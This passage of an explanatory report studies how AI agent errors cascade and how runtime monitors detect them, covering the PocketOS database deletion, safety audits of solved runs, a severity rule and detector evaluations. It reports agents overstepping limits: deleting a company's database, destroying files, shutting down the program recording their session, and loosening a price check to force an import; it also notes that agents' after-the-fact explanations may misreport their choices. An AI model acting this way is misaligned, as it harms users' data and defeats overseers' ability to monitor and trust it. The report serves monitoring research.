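The early reports wrongly describe months of data as permanently lost. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane said that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back.

The two companies describe the backups differently. Crane said they sat on the same volume as the live data and disappeared with it. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies offsite in case of disasters. PocketOS therefore lost access to its recent backups, but some copies may have survived.

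The agent's explanation is the weakest evidence. Crane asked the agent what had happened and published its reply, which Jacobs quotes as if Crane had written it about himself. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and had checked neither the volume's identifier nor Railway's documentation. A log of the run could confirm that it skipped those checks. The guess is harder to confirm, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and can produce a plausible story that doesn't match how it chose the action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey, includes this kind of after-the-fact explanation in its list of agent failures.

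If the agent's explanation is right, the chain contained only two or three errors. The agent treated deletion as a way to fix a credentials problem, assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and sent the request, though the last two could count as one error. The credentials problem was not one of the agent's errors.

The harm depended much more on the systems around the agent than on the number of errors. The token gave too much access, the deletion took effect immediately, and the ordinary backups were tied to the volume. Offsite copies made the outcome much less serious than it had first looked. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. The same mistaken request would still interrupt the service, but PocketOS could now undo it.

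### Unsafe actions in runs that pass

Harmful actions can also hide in runs that seem to have gone well. Rahman and colleagues used language models to search their runs for unsafe actions, including the runs that had solved the task. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65:

- All 65 were unnecessary for the task.
- In 97%, the agent did not acknowledge any risk.
- 75% were irreversible.
- The most common were overwritten files (19), deleted data (17) and destroyed databases (13).

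In one run, the agent deleted the packages installed in its environment. In another, it shut down the program that was recording its session, and the run still counted as solved. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent cleared files or freed other resources to keep going. Long runs may therefore be riskier even when they don't contain a long chain of errors.

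More than half (54%) of the unsafe actions occurred in steps labelled correct. The labels measure progress on the task, which an agent may make by deleting somebody's data to free disk space. A severity measure based on counting wrong steps would miss these actions.

How common such actions are is uncertain, because the two judges disagreed about this more than about anything else. Rahman and colleagues estimate that between 3 and 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs, or about 0.3% to 1.2%, contained an irreversible, destructive action.

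The audit also allows a rough check on the invented 5% in the irreversibility calculation. About 49 of the 65 actions were irreversible, and the runs contained 6,967 classified mistakes, or roughly 0.7 irreversible actions per 100 mistakes. Lowering r from 5% to 0.7% reduces the chance of an irreversible action within ten errors from 40% to about 7%. Even 0.7% may be too high for these runs, since many of the actions happened on steps that did not count as mistakes. But the agents worked in test environments, and an agent with access to a company's live systems can reach far more things that can't be replaced.

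### An illustrative grading rule

Nobody appears to have validated a published severity scale for agent error cascades by checking its grades against the harm that followed. Published ratings are often the researchers' own judgement. Syed and colleagues call theirs "author-assigned illustrative assessments". They consider how far the harm could reach, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could detect the problem before it did harm.

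Their examples fit the view that the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. They rate a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service as "high", and a single wrong setting in a cloud system that leads to data loss as "critical". But every example in their table is rated either high or critical, so the table gives little help with the minor problems that make up most of an agent's log.

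The following rule is also only an illustration. It starts from the worst action that the agent has taken or is about to take:

| Level | Worst action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reads something, or changes only the agent's own working files |
| 2 | Changes something that other people or programs use, but there is a tested way to restore it |
| 3 | Does something that nobody can fully undo, with limited harm |
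| 4 | Does something that nobody can fully undo, with serious harm, such as the loss of a company's data |

The grade then rises by one level, up to a maximum of 4, if at least two of these are true:

- **Length:** the chain contains three or more errors.
- **Spread:** the errors have changed at least two separate things outside the agent's working files.
- **No correction:** the agent has received evidence against the error and carried on.

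The model has to write a request before the harness carries it out, so the rule can include an action that is about to happen. The table below applies the rule to the price-file run, first with only the actions already taken and then with the next request included. In this example, the shop has tested its backups.

| Point in the run | Errors in the chain | Next request | Grade for actions taken | Grade including the next request |
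|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 3 | 1 | Write the conversion script | 1 | 1 |
| After step 6 | 4 | Loosen the price check | 2 | 3 |
| After step 8 | 6 | Email 400 customers | 3 | 4 |
| After step 9 | 7 | Display the old and new prices | 4 | 4 |

After step 3, the agent has made a wrong assumption and is about to write a file of its own, so the cascade is at grade 1. By the end of step 6, the database has rejected the prices twice and the agent has carried on. The length of the chain and the lack of correction raise the grade to 2. The agent's next request would weaken a check that protects the whole shop, so the grade rises to 3, although the live prices are still correct.

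After step 8, the wrong prices are in the live database. The shop can restore the correct ones, so the starting level is 2, and the rule raises it to 3. The emails start at level 3 because nobody can unsend them, and the rule raises them to 4. Including the next request in the grade brings the cascade to level 4 before the agent sends any emails.

The grade of 4 is probably too harsh because it puts 400 embarrassing emails on the same level as the deletion at PocketOS. A team using the rule might want a fifth level to separate them. The thresholds are also arbitrary, and there is no evidence that three errors is a better threshold than four.

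The rule handles the extreme cases sensibly. Twenty failed reads would start at level 1 and could rise only to level 2, even if they formed a chain and the agent had ignored every error message. The PocketOS deletion would start at level 4 even without a long chain.

That grade depends on knowing what the deletion would reach. A monitoring program that relied on the same assumption the agent apparently made about the staging environment would have placed the request at level 2. The rule should therefore default to the highest plausible level when nobody has established what an action can reach or whether it can be undone. This will sometimes delay harmless work, especially in poorly documented systems.

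Level 1 also has a gap, because an agent that changes nothing can still do harm if somebody acts on its report. For example, an agent that only reads a file and writes a sentence could misread a patient's test results and tell a doctor that they are normal. Syed and colleagues also sort agents by where they work, and place healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems in the highest of four risk tiers. A hospital could use such a tier to set a minimum grade for any uncorrected error.

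To validate a rule like this, researchers would need real cascades with known consequences. They could grade each one using only what was known at the time, then check whether higher grades went with greater losses. They would also have to compare the rule with a simpler one based only on the worst action, since length, spread and lack of correction might add very little.

### Severity and the alarm score

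Monitoring software usually produces an alarm score, which measures how strongly the signals in a run indicate a problem. The alarm score and the severity of a cascade can move in opposite directions.

In the price-file run, a detector that counted recent failures would give its highest score after step 6, when the database had just rejected the prices for a second time. By step 8 the agent had loosened the price check and the live import had gone through without an error message, so the score might have fallen even though severity had risen. At step 11 a timeout from the overloaded file server would raise the score again, although it added nothing to the harm.

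The price-file run produced some warning signals, but a detector that looked only for failed calls would have missed the PocketOS deletion, because the deletion was an authenticated request that Railway's system accepted normally.

How urgent a possible error is depends on the harm it would do as well as its alarm score. Suppose a mistaken deletion would cost a company $100,000 and a failed read would cost it $1. A 1% chance that the deletion is a mistake is an expected loss of $1,000, while a 99% chance that the read will fail is an expected loss of 99 cents. The company should check the deletion first, even though the evidence of an error is much weaker there.

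## How can a cascade be detected while the agent is still running?

During a run, a monitor can use only the steps taken so far, and after each one it must decide whether to raise an alarm. Counting failed tool calls takes the least compute but misses silent errors. Other monitors learn what normal or failing runs look like, have a language model judge each step, or compare the agent's claims with the results its tools returned. In published tests, all of them miss many failures. The most precise are checks written for one kind of error.

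Any monitor can catch more cascades by raising more alarms, so its detection rate means little without its false alarm rate, the share of healthy runs that trigger an alarm. Researchers usually treat a run as healthy if it solved the task, although such runs can contain harmful actions.

### Counting visible errors

*SNAGLINE*, a Python package for monitoring agents, by default raises an alarm after three errors in a row, which suits a sudden breakdown, or after three errors within ten steps, which suits a slower one. It counts only failed tool calls unless the operator changes a setting. It never reads the content of prompts or responses, and its developers measured a median overhead of about two microseconds per step, so it can run on every step of a very long task. In their tests, the rules fired on staged failures, such as five failed tool calls in a row, which confirms that the code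 works but doesn't show how many real cascades it would catch.

In the price-file run, the database rejects the import at steps 5 and 6, but step 7 runs without an error, so the first rule never fires. The second rule fires at step 11, but only because the file server happens to be overloaded and the upload times out, which adds a third error. By then the agent has already emailed 400 customers. *SNAGLINE* also checks for loops, which by default means three identical actions within 12 steps. The agent runs the same test import only twice, at steps 5 and 6, and the import at step 8 counts as a different action because it goes to the live database.

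### CUSUM

A counting window gives an error from nine steps ago the same weight as one just now, then drops it completely. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", lets errors fade gradually. The statistician E. S. Page described it in 1954 for inspecting industrial output. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that the same family of methods suits deployed language models, because both tasks require noticing quickly that a process has changed without raising too many false alarms.

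CUSUM updates a score S after every step:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is 1 if step t contains a visible error and 0 if it doesn't. Each step subtracts the constant k from the score S, so the effect of an occasional error soon fades. The score can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long run without errors could push it so low that later errors would go unnoticed. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h.

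With k = 0.2 and h = 1.5, the price-file run gives these scores:

| Step | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible error (x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score (S) | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The alarm comes at step 6, just before the agent loosens the price check. These settings suit the example, but they also cause false alarms in healthy runs. Suppose each step of a healthy run has a 3% chance of a visible error, independent of the other steps. The probability that two neighbouring steps both fail is then 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%. A run of 100 steps has 99 neighbouring pairs, and in about 8% of these runs at least one pair will fail together and set off the alarm. Three errors within seven steps also set it off, which raises the share of healthy runs with a false alarm to about 9%.

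| Rule | Alarm in the price-file run | False alarms in healthy 100-step runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three errors in a row | None | 0.3% |
| Three errors within ten steps | Step 11 | 6% |
| CUSUM (k = 0.2, h = 1.5) | Step 6 | 9% |

Raising h to 1.7 would stop isolated pairs from triggering the alarm, but CUSUM would then miss the cascade in the price-file run, where the score never goes above 1.6. The percentages in the table are probably too low for real agents, whose errors cluster in hard tasks and outages even when nothing serious is wrong. Operators would do better to choose k and h from logs of their own healthy runs.

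Counts are more informative when combined. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) computed 31 simple measures after each step of a web agent's run, including repeated actions, loops and failed commands. A logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) then estimated whether the run had gone off track. In tests on 2,183 runs with five models, the probability that it rated an off-track moment as riskier than an on-track one was between 68% and 85%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Guessing would give 50%, and the agents' own statements of confidence gave 54% to 69%.

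### What counting misses

For a silent error, x is 0, so neither a counting rule nor CUSUM reacts to it. Seven of the nine errors in the price-file chain were silent. If the shop's database had not checked prices, the CUSUM score would have stayed at zero until the time-out at step 11.

The end of a run often gives no warning either. Of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 84.1% ended on a step labelled correct, though many of these would have shown errors earlier. Searching the log for suspicious text patterns also missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions in the same researchers' safety audit.

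*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, with an explicit failure signal appearing at some point after the agent's first edit in 40 of its 47 coding runs. In the other seven, the agent failed without one, usually by submitting a patch that didn't fix the problem. But a signal can come too late. In one 84-step run on a bug in Django, a web framework, the decisive step was step 9, the point of no return was step 40, and the first explicit failure signal after an edit came at step 42.

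*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar delay when looking for any evidence of failure, not just error messages. Three language models read failed agent runs and conversations and rated how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns were highly relevant, depending on the dataset, and the first of these came on average 59% to 84% of the way through. Three of the five datasets contain conversations, and in the two that contain agent runs, the averages were 63% and 69%.

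The decisive errors came much earlier in the 47 coding runs, at a median of 28% of the way through. But a monitor can miss the step where an agent mistakes cents for dollars and notice a problem only when a kettle is priced at $1,999. The ratings may also exaggerate the delay, because a model that has seen how a run ended may give more weight to the turns where the failure became obvious.

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) suggests that running a coding agent several times and looking for disagreement often fails to expose silent errors. When an agent silently got a task wrong, its wrong patches were nearly identical across runs, because it misread the task in the same way each time. Also running a different model might help, since on 16 tasks only one of the four models tested made such an error, but on seven tasks at least three did.

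### Monitors trained only on healthy runs

A monitor can also learn what healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when a run stops resembling them. This needs no examples of failure, which are hard to collect in all their variety. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors of this kind and tested them on 2,823 runs, mostly by small open models. The main one works as follows:

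1. It converts each step into 43 or more numbers. They describe the step's text, how uncertain the model was about its words, and the action itself, including its type, its duration and whether it failed.
2. A small neural network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far.
3. The monitor measures how far the prediction was off and adds up these surprises with CUSUM. It keeps separate sums for text, uncertainty and actions, so that a change in one of them isn't diluted by the other two.
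4. The largest of the three sums is the alarm score. The threshold is set so that only a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, would exceed it.

CUSUM is useful because an agent can drift so slowly that no single step is surprising. Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds, far less time than a call to a language model.

To measure detection, Dubey introduced failures into runs deliberately. The results varied a lot between the nine sets of runs, and not every set contained every type of failure:

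| Introduced failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating actions in a loop | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Garbled data in a tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document in a tool result | 0–20% |

The monitor is much better at detecting changes in an agent's behaviour than errors in its information. The same was true on a dataset from another project, where it detected 51% of runs in which an agent used excessive privileges but only 4% of those in which an agent gave inaccurate information. Dubey then added measurements of the tool results themselves, such as how well a result matched the query. In one version of the monitor, this raised the detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. But a plausible wrong number still can't be detected without something to compare it with,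 and this would apply to the misread prices.

Detection also depends on how long the run continues after it goes wrong, because the CUSUM score takes time to build up. Dubey compared the main monitor with a simpler one that keeps no running total. The main monitor's detection rate was higher than the simpler one's by 9 percentage points when a run had at most three steps left after the failure began, by 14 points with four to eight steps left, and by 40 points with nine or more.

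On the public dataset AFTraj-2K, the main monitor detected 51% of failures with at least nine steps left and none with three or fewer. Most failures (61%) had three or fewer steps left, so it detected only 5% overall. Such a monitor is much more likely to catch a long cascade in time, but only if the serious harm comes late, and serious harm can take a single request, as the deletion at PocketOS did.

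These monitors also have to be fitted separately for each model. Dubey calibrated one on runs by Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. It raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and separated failed runs from healthy ones barely better than chance (0.527, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, it scored 0.885. Fitting the network takes under two seconds, but the operator first has to collect new healthy runs, and may have to do so whenever the model, tools or settings change.

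The monitors did worse on failures that arose on their own than on failures introduced deliberately. In 30 runs with the model set to produce more random output, 11 failed. Seven of the agents stopped without giving an answer, three made up a count, and one mixed in unsupported material. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts, and their false alarm rate was 36% even with a baseline from runs at the same setting. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or just a tool call caught all seven missing answers, with no false alarms. These rates are very uncertain because there were only 11 failures, but the detection rates for introduced failures probably overstate how well the monitors would work in ordinary use.

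### Monitors trained on how runs ended

An operator who has many finished runs and knows which ones succeeded can train a monitor to predict failure directly. Each run's outcome serves as the label for its earlier steps, so nobody has to mark individual errors.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts failure while the agent is running. A program extracts the action, tool, arguments, result and status from each step. A small neural network reads these records in order and, after every step, estimates the chance that the run will end in failure within a set number of further steps. The operator chooses this number, called the warning horizon. If the horizon is unlimited, the network estimates the chance that the run will fail at all.

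PrefixGuard detected between 56% and 93% of failed runs across four benchmarks, which included web browsing, customer service and terminal tasks. Its threshold was set for a 10% false alarm rate. That rate is a target based on earlier successful runs, and the actual rate on new runs can differ.

Some older methods from business-process monitoring and log analysis detected as many failures as PrefixGuard on some benchmarks, but PrefixGuard raised its alarms earlier, while theirs came just before the end of the run. In one 20-step run, an agent was trying to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone, and PrefixGuard's first alarm came at step 13. The agent went on to repeat repairs that had already failed, never switched the phone from 2G to a faster network, and finally handed the problem over unsolved.

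Longer horizons gave earlier warnings but did not always catch more failures. Steps long before a failure often look like steps in a successful run, so labelling them as signs of failure makes the training data noisier. Pan and colleagues avoid this by starting the "off track" label at the first serious error that the agent never corrects. A language model marks those errors. In a check on 150 runs, 80% of its choices were within one step of a human's.

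Baidya and colleagues kept the outcome labels but trained their monitor to focus on the few most informative turns. This raised its best accuracy from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, and from 92.5% to 94.6% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The gains are modest, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Operators can also use a setting to choose between earlier and more accurate alarms without retraining the monitor.

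A monitor trained on outcomes will also treat a harmful run as healthy if the run passed its test. Huang and colleagues derived a simplified model of agent behaviour from PrefixGuard and used it to check customer-service runs against five rules for using the shop's tools. They found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful.

### Stopping failed runs to save money

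Some monitors are designed to reduce costs rather than prevent harm. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models of seven to eight billion parameters to predict whether a coding agent's run would fail. Every three steps, starting at step 5, the monitor reads the step number and the three most recent actions with their results. If the estimated risk of failure passes a threshold, the monitor ends the run. *StopLoss* set this threshold using earlier successful runs, with the goal of stopping no more than 5% of them.

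They tested StopLoss on two sets of software tasks, SWE-bench Verified and part of the more expensive SWE-bench Pro:

| Tasks and agent's model | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0% | 1.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5% | 27.8% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.8% | 8.4% | −30.6% |

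With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same threshold stopped 1% of successful runs on Verified and almost 28% on Pro. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs may be part of the reason, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. But the median successful run took 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, which adds only one check, so a shift in the scores seems likely to matter more.

The researchers also derived a simple condition for when a monitor pays for itself. Let g be the share of running costs that it saves by stopping runs, m the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and r the share of successful runs it stops by mistake. The cost per solved task falls only if:

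g > m + r

As a monitor for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, Claude Opus 5 was much better at recognizing failures. It stopped 32.3% of failing runs and 4.3% of successful ones. Stopping these runs saved 16% of the running costs, but monitoring added 44.9%, so each solved task cost about a third more. Opus 5 might still be the better choice for a company worried about losing its database, since StopLoss stopped none of the failing runs. The condition counts a run that fails harmlessly the same as one that deletes customer records.

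A monitor on the same schedule would have trouble with the price-file run. Its first check would cover steps 3 to 5, which leaves out the supplier's note about cents in step 2. Its second check would come at step 8, after the wrong prices had gone live. It could still prevent the emails if it flagged the loosened price check as suspicious.

### Language models that judge each step

A language model that reads the whole run so far could compare the conversion script with the supplier's note, so it is one of the few monitors that might catch the mistake about cents at step 4, before anything visible goes wrong.

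*AgentForesight* (2026) trains a model to read everything so far after each step and either let the team of agents continue or raise an alarm. Its dataset, AFTraj-2K, covers programming, mathematics and research questions, all with agents running on GPT-5.4-mini. According to Dubey, the seven-billion-parameter version of the model scores 66.44 out of 100 on the dataset's main measure, which combines the share of failures it finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Dubey's own monitor, which is much cheaper to run, detected only 5% of the failures on the same dataset. The two results use different measures, but the trained model probably does perform better.

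A model without special training can do much worse. Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rate 200 partial runs, and it ranked them by risk no better than a simple statistical method based on counts of actions. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, and it detected 55% of failures with a false alarm rate of about 5%. It caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of corrupted tool results. Dubey's statistical monitor detected all the corrupted results on the same runs.

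The two methods miss different failures, which is a reason to combine them. The statistical monitor could watch every step and call the judge only when its own score is inconclusive. In Dubey's simulation, this took 6% as many calls as judging every step but caught only 43% as many failures, so an operator would save money mainly by accepting more misses.

Judging every step is expensive because the judge processes all the earlier steps again at each new one. For a run of 100 steps, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps, unless the system can reuse earlier computation. Even a judge given only a short window can cost more than the agent. Liang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check 425 runs with a short window, and the checks cost $33.20, while the runs cost $28.44. StopLoss monitored the same runs for $0.44.

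### Checks against tool results

A program can detect some errors without prediction by working out the right answer itself. If an agent reports a total, the program can add up the figures that the agent's tools returned and compare its sum with the agent's total.

Dubey compared such a check with the statistical monitor on the same runs. The check detected 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor detected 54% and raised false alarms in 11 of the 63 (17%). Adding a second check, which tested whether the agent had made every tool call the task required, raised detection to 96%.

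The 60% is somewhat too high, because Dubey wrote the checks after looking at the failures in those runs. On 120 later runs, with the checks unchanged, the check that recomputes the total detected 54% of failures, and both checks together detected 93%. There were again no false alarms, this time in 64 healthy runs. The recomputation caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of eight invented results. It also worked without adjustment on runs by Llama 3.1 8B, where the statistical monitor had needed recalibration, although only ten of those runs were healthy.

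These results come from tasks that suit the method. Each one ended in a total that a program could recompute, and Dubey knew in advance which tool calls were necessary. A task like building a website would need different checks, and many of its requirements would be hard to express as a calculation.

Timing is another limitation. A program can check a total only once the agent has stated one, usually at the end of the run. That is early enough if only the answer can do harm, but too late if the agent has been changing a database along the way. Other checks can run sooner, such as one of Dubey's that compares every tool result with the forms the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with corrupted results. Of the 218 runs it flagged, it caught 215 within one step of the failure's start.

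A check can also miss an error its author didn't anticipate. Another of Dubey's programs requires every amount of money an agent states to come from a tool result, or from arithmetic on tool results. In the price-file run, the kettle's price of 1,999 would pass, because that number is in the supplier's file. A better check for the shop would compare each new price with the old one and stop the import if many had risen a hundredfold. If the check ran outside the agent's control, just before the import at step 8, the agent couldn't loosen it as it did the database's price check.

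### Limiting false alarms across a whole run

A monitor that scores every step is more likely to raise a false alarm the longer the run lasts. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a healthy run with 20 checks has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20). The threshold therefore has to account for the whole run, even though its length isn't known in advance.

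Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, address this with a sequential test, a statistical test that remains valid however often someone looks at the result. It can use step scores from any source, such as a language-model judge. After each step, it calculates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one:

M = (probability of these scores in a failed run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run)

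M starts at 1, and each new score multiplies it by how many times as likely that score is in a failed run as in a successful one, given the earlier scores. If the first score is twice as likely in a failed run, M becomes 2. If the second is four times as likely, M becomes 8, and if the third is three times as likely, M becomes 24. A score that is more likely in a successful run makes M smaller.

To keep the false alarm rate within a chosen limit, alpha, the test raises an alarm when M reaches 1/alpha. For a limit of 5%, that is 20, so the alarm would come at the third score in this example. This works because, in a successful run, M has an average that stays at 1, like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts, because a higher chance would mean fair bets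 made a profit on average.

This guarantee requires the exact probability of every sequence of scores, which nobody knows. E-valuator estimates the ratio from past runs, and errors in the estimate can break the guarantee. A variant that used the 1/alpha threshold with estimated ratios exceeded its limit on two datasets, though only slightly on one (41% with a limit of 40%).

E-valuator therefore uses a separate group of successful runs to set its threshold instead. It records the highest value of M that each run reached and picks a threshold that few of them exceeded, with a margin for chance. This limits the false alarm rate with high probability, but not with certainty. For an operator to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs. For a limit of 1%, it needs at least 299. With fewer runs, it never raises an alarm.

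Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and general questions. On one set of questions that require several lookups, with the false alarm limit set at 40%, it detected 78% of failures and raised false alarms on 31% of successful runs. Using the judge's scores directly, they detected 84% of failures but had false alarms on 60% of successful runs. A 40% limit would be far too high for most operators, and a stricter one would catch fewer failures. The tests involved no databases or customer emails, so they provide little evidence about long runs with actions that change state.

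The method limits only false alarms. If a judge gives the misread prices the same score as correct ones, the test will stay within its limit and miss the cascade. The limit also applies only to runs like those used to set the threshold. A threshold can fail badly on other runs, as when the false alarm rate of Dubey's monitor rose to 75% on a different model. Xie suggests that when a system's behaviour changes, operators may need to suspend the old guarantee and rebuild it from new data. For E-valuator, that means collecting new successful runs whenever the model changes.

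## How far can a detector's reported accuracy be trusted?

Two of the counting rules raised an alarm in the price-file run. CUSUM raised it before the wrong prices went live, but the rule of three errors within ten steps raised it only after the agent had emailed the customers. A test that counts only whether a failing run triggered an alarm gives full marks to both rules, and also to a program that raises an alarm at step 1, before the agent has done anything wrong.

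### What a fair test measures

A fair test first sets the false alarm rate at a level the operator could tolerate. It then measures the share of failing runs the detector catches, the delay between the first mistake and the alarm, and how often the alarm comes before the first irreversible action.

Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with older methods at the same target false alarm rate. Two of the older methods caught between 81% and 100% of failed runs on three of the four benchmarks, but none of the older methods scored above 0.12 for earliness, compared with 0.15 to 0.39 for PrefixGuard. The test had no labels for individual errors, so it couldn't measure the delay between the first mistake and the alarm.

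Many studies instead report a single number, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it effectively averages performance over all possible thresholds, including some that would flag half of all healthy runs.

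Suppose a test has 100 failing runs and 100 healthy ones. The ten highest scores belong to healthy runs in which the agent did something unusual but harmless. The failing runs come next, followed by the other 90 healthy runs. Each failing run scores higher than 90 of the 100 healthy ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. But an operator who accepts false alarms on only 5% of healthy runs has to set the threshold among those top ten scores, and will detect no failures.

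Dubey's main monitor had a similar problem on the public dataset AFTraj-2K. Its AUROC was 0.745, but with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms at that rate would catch. On another dataset, ATBench, its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.779), but it detected 31% of the unsafe runs.

### When failures are rare

In a separate test, Dubey's statistical monitor detected 54% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy ones. Operators will mostly notice something else, the share of alarms that are right, which also depends on how often runs fail:

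share of alarms that are right = d × f / (d × f + a × (1 − f))

Here d is the detection rate, a is the false alarm rate and f is the share of runs that fail.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and 200 of them fail. The monitor catches 108 of the failures and raises false alarms on 136 of the 800 healthy runs, so about 44% of its alarms are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 runs fail, the same monitor, with the same detection and false alarm rates, catches about 11 failures and raises about 167 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms are right. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% without losing any detections would raise that share to about 52%.

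*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) makes the same calculation for a detector that caught 63% of failures with a 10% false alarm rate. The detector's alarms would be right 25% of the time if 5% of runs failed, and 6% of the time if 1% failed. In the test data, 87% of runs had failed, and about 98% of the alarms were right. A vendor could truthfully quote the 98%, but that figure would be almost no use to a customer whose agent rarely fails.

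Low false alarm rates are also hard to prove. Dubey's check of stated totals raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, but a check that wrongly flags 4.6% of healthy runs would have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.954^63 ≈ 0.05). If 2% of runs failed, a check with that false alarm rate and the 60% detection rate from the same test would be right in only about a fifth of its alarms. The evidence is stronger for the check on the form of tool results, which flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. By the same reasoning, that puts its false alarm rate below about 0.2%.

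### Rules that never read the run

A method can also score well without recognizing any errors. Naagarajan and Streif tested how closely simple rules based on a run's length or a step's position in the run could match methods that read the content.

The main set of runs comes from τ-bench, where an agent changes flight bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The failures were silent, meaning the agent missed the goal without crashing.

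The researchers replayed each failed run against a fresh database and checked at each point whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. The decisive step was the one that made this impossible. In 530 of 596 failures, no step made it impossible. The agent had stopped too early or handed the customer to a human, and somebody could still have completed the task correctly. By convention, the label for these failures is the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run.

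A rule that always names the last step therefore scores well. It matched the label in 67% of failed booking runs by Llama 3.1 70B, 88% of those by the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and 96% of the 8B model's failed shop runs. No method that read the runs did as well, including a GPT-4o judge. Part of the gap came from a difference in definition, because judges tended to look for an early cause. When the researchers explained the labeling convention to another judge, its accuracy rose from 5% to 31% on the 70B model's booking runs and from 41% to 85% on the 8B model's, still below the rule.

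The rule's advantage disappeared on 38 failures with a decisive step that replay had confirmed. The best rule based on position found that step 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess. (Guessing does this well because many of the runs have only a few steps.)

Guessing the decisive step from its position works less well on Who&When, where that step falls nearer the middle of the run. The dataset has labelling problems of its own, but six of ten published results on it clearly beat the best of three rules: always naming the first, the middle or the last step. On one part of the dataset, the strongest method found 51.6% of decisive steps, while always naming the first step found 15.9%. But always naming the second step found 26%, slightly more than the best result in the paper that introduced the dataset. Studies of tracing methods should therefore report how much each method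 improves on several such rules.

For detecting failures, the obvious shortcut is length, since agents often keep working for a while before they give up. Naagarajan and Streif compared it with several detectors on 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, of which only 64 succeeded:

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's internal states | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.670 |
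| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Difference between the text and that of successful runs | 0.551 |
| A language model's judgement | 0.433 |

How well transcript length predicts failure depends on the task. Its AUROC was 0.740 on flight bookings but 0.456 on shop orders, where failing runs were slightly shorter than successful ones.

Internal states are the thousands of numbers a model computes as it processes its input. The detector records them at each step, just before the agent acts, and estimates their average and spread from successful runs. A step's score is its distance from that average, and the run's score is its highest step score. A longer run has more chances of a high score, so length could account for some of the 0.787. The figure fell to 0.679 after the researchers removed the statistical effect of transcript length.

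On failures in which no tool had returned an error, the detector's AUROC was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720), so it may be only slightly better than chance on the errors that operators most need help with. On mathematical and financial questions, transcript length did at least as well as the model's internal states in three of seven tests. To use the detector, operators also need access to those internal states, which companies that sell a model through an API don't normally provide.

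A text detector's score in a simulation can depend on which model plays the customer. When a smaller open model replaced GPT-4o in that role, the text detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547. The internal-state detector held up better, with its AUROC rising from 0.781 to 0.810.

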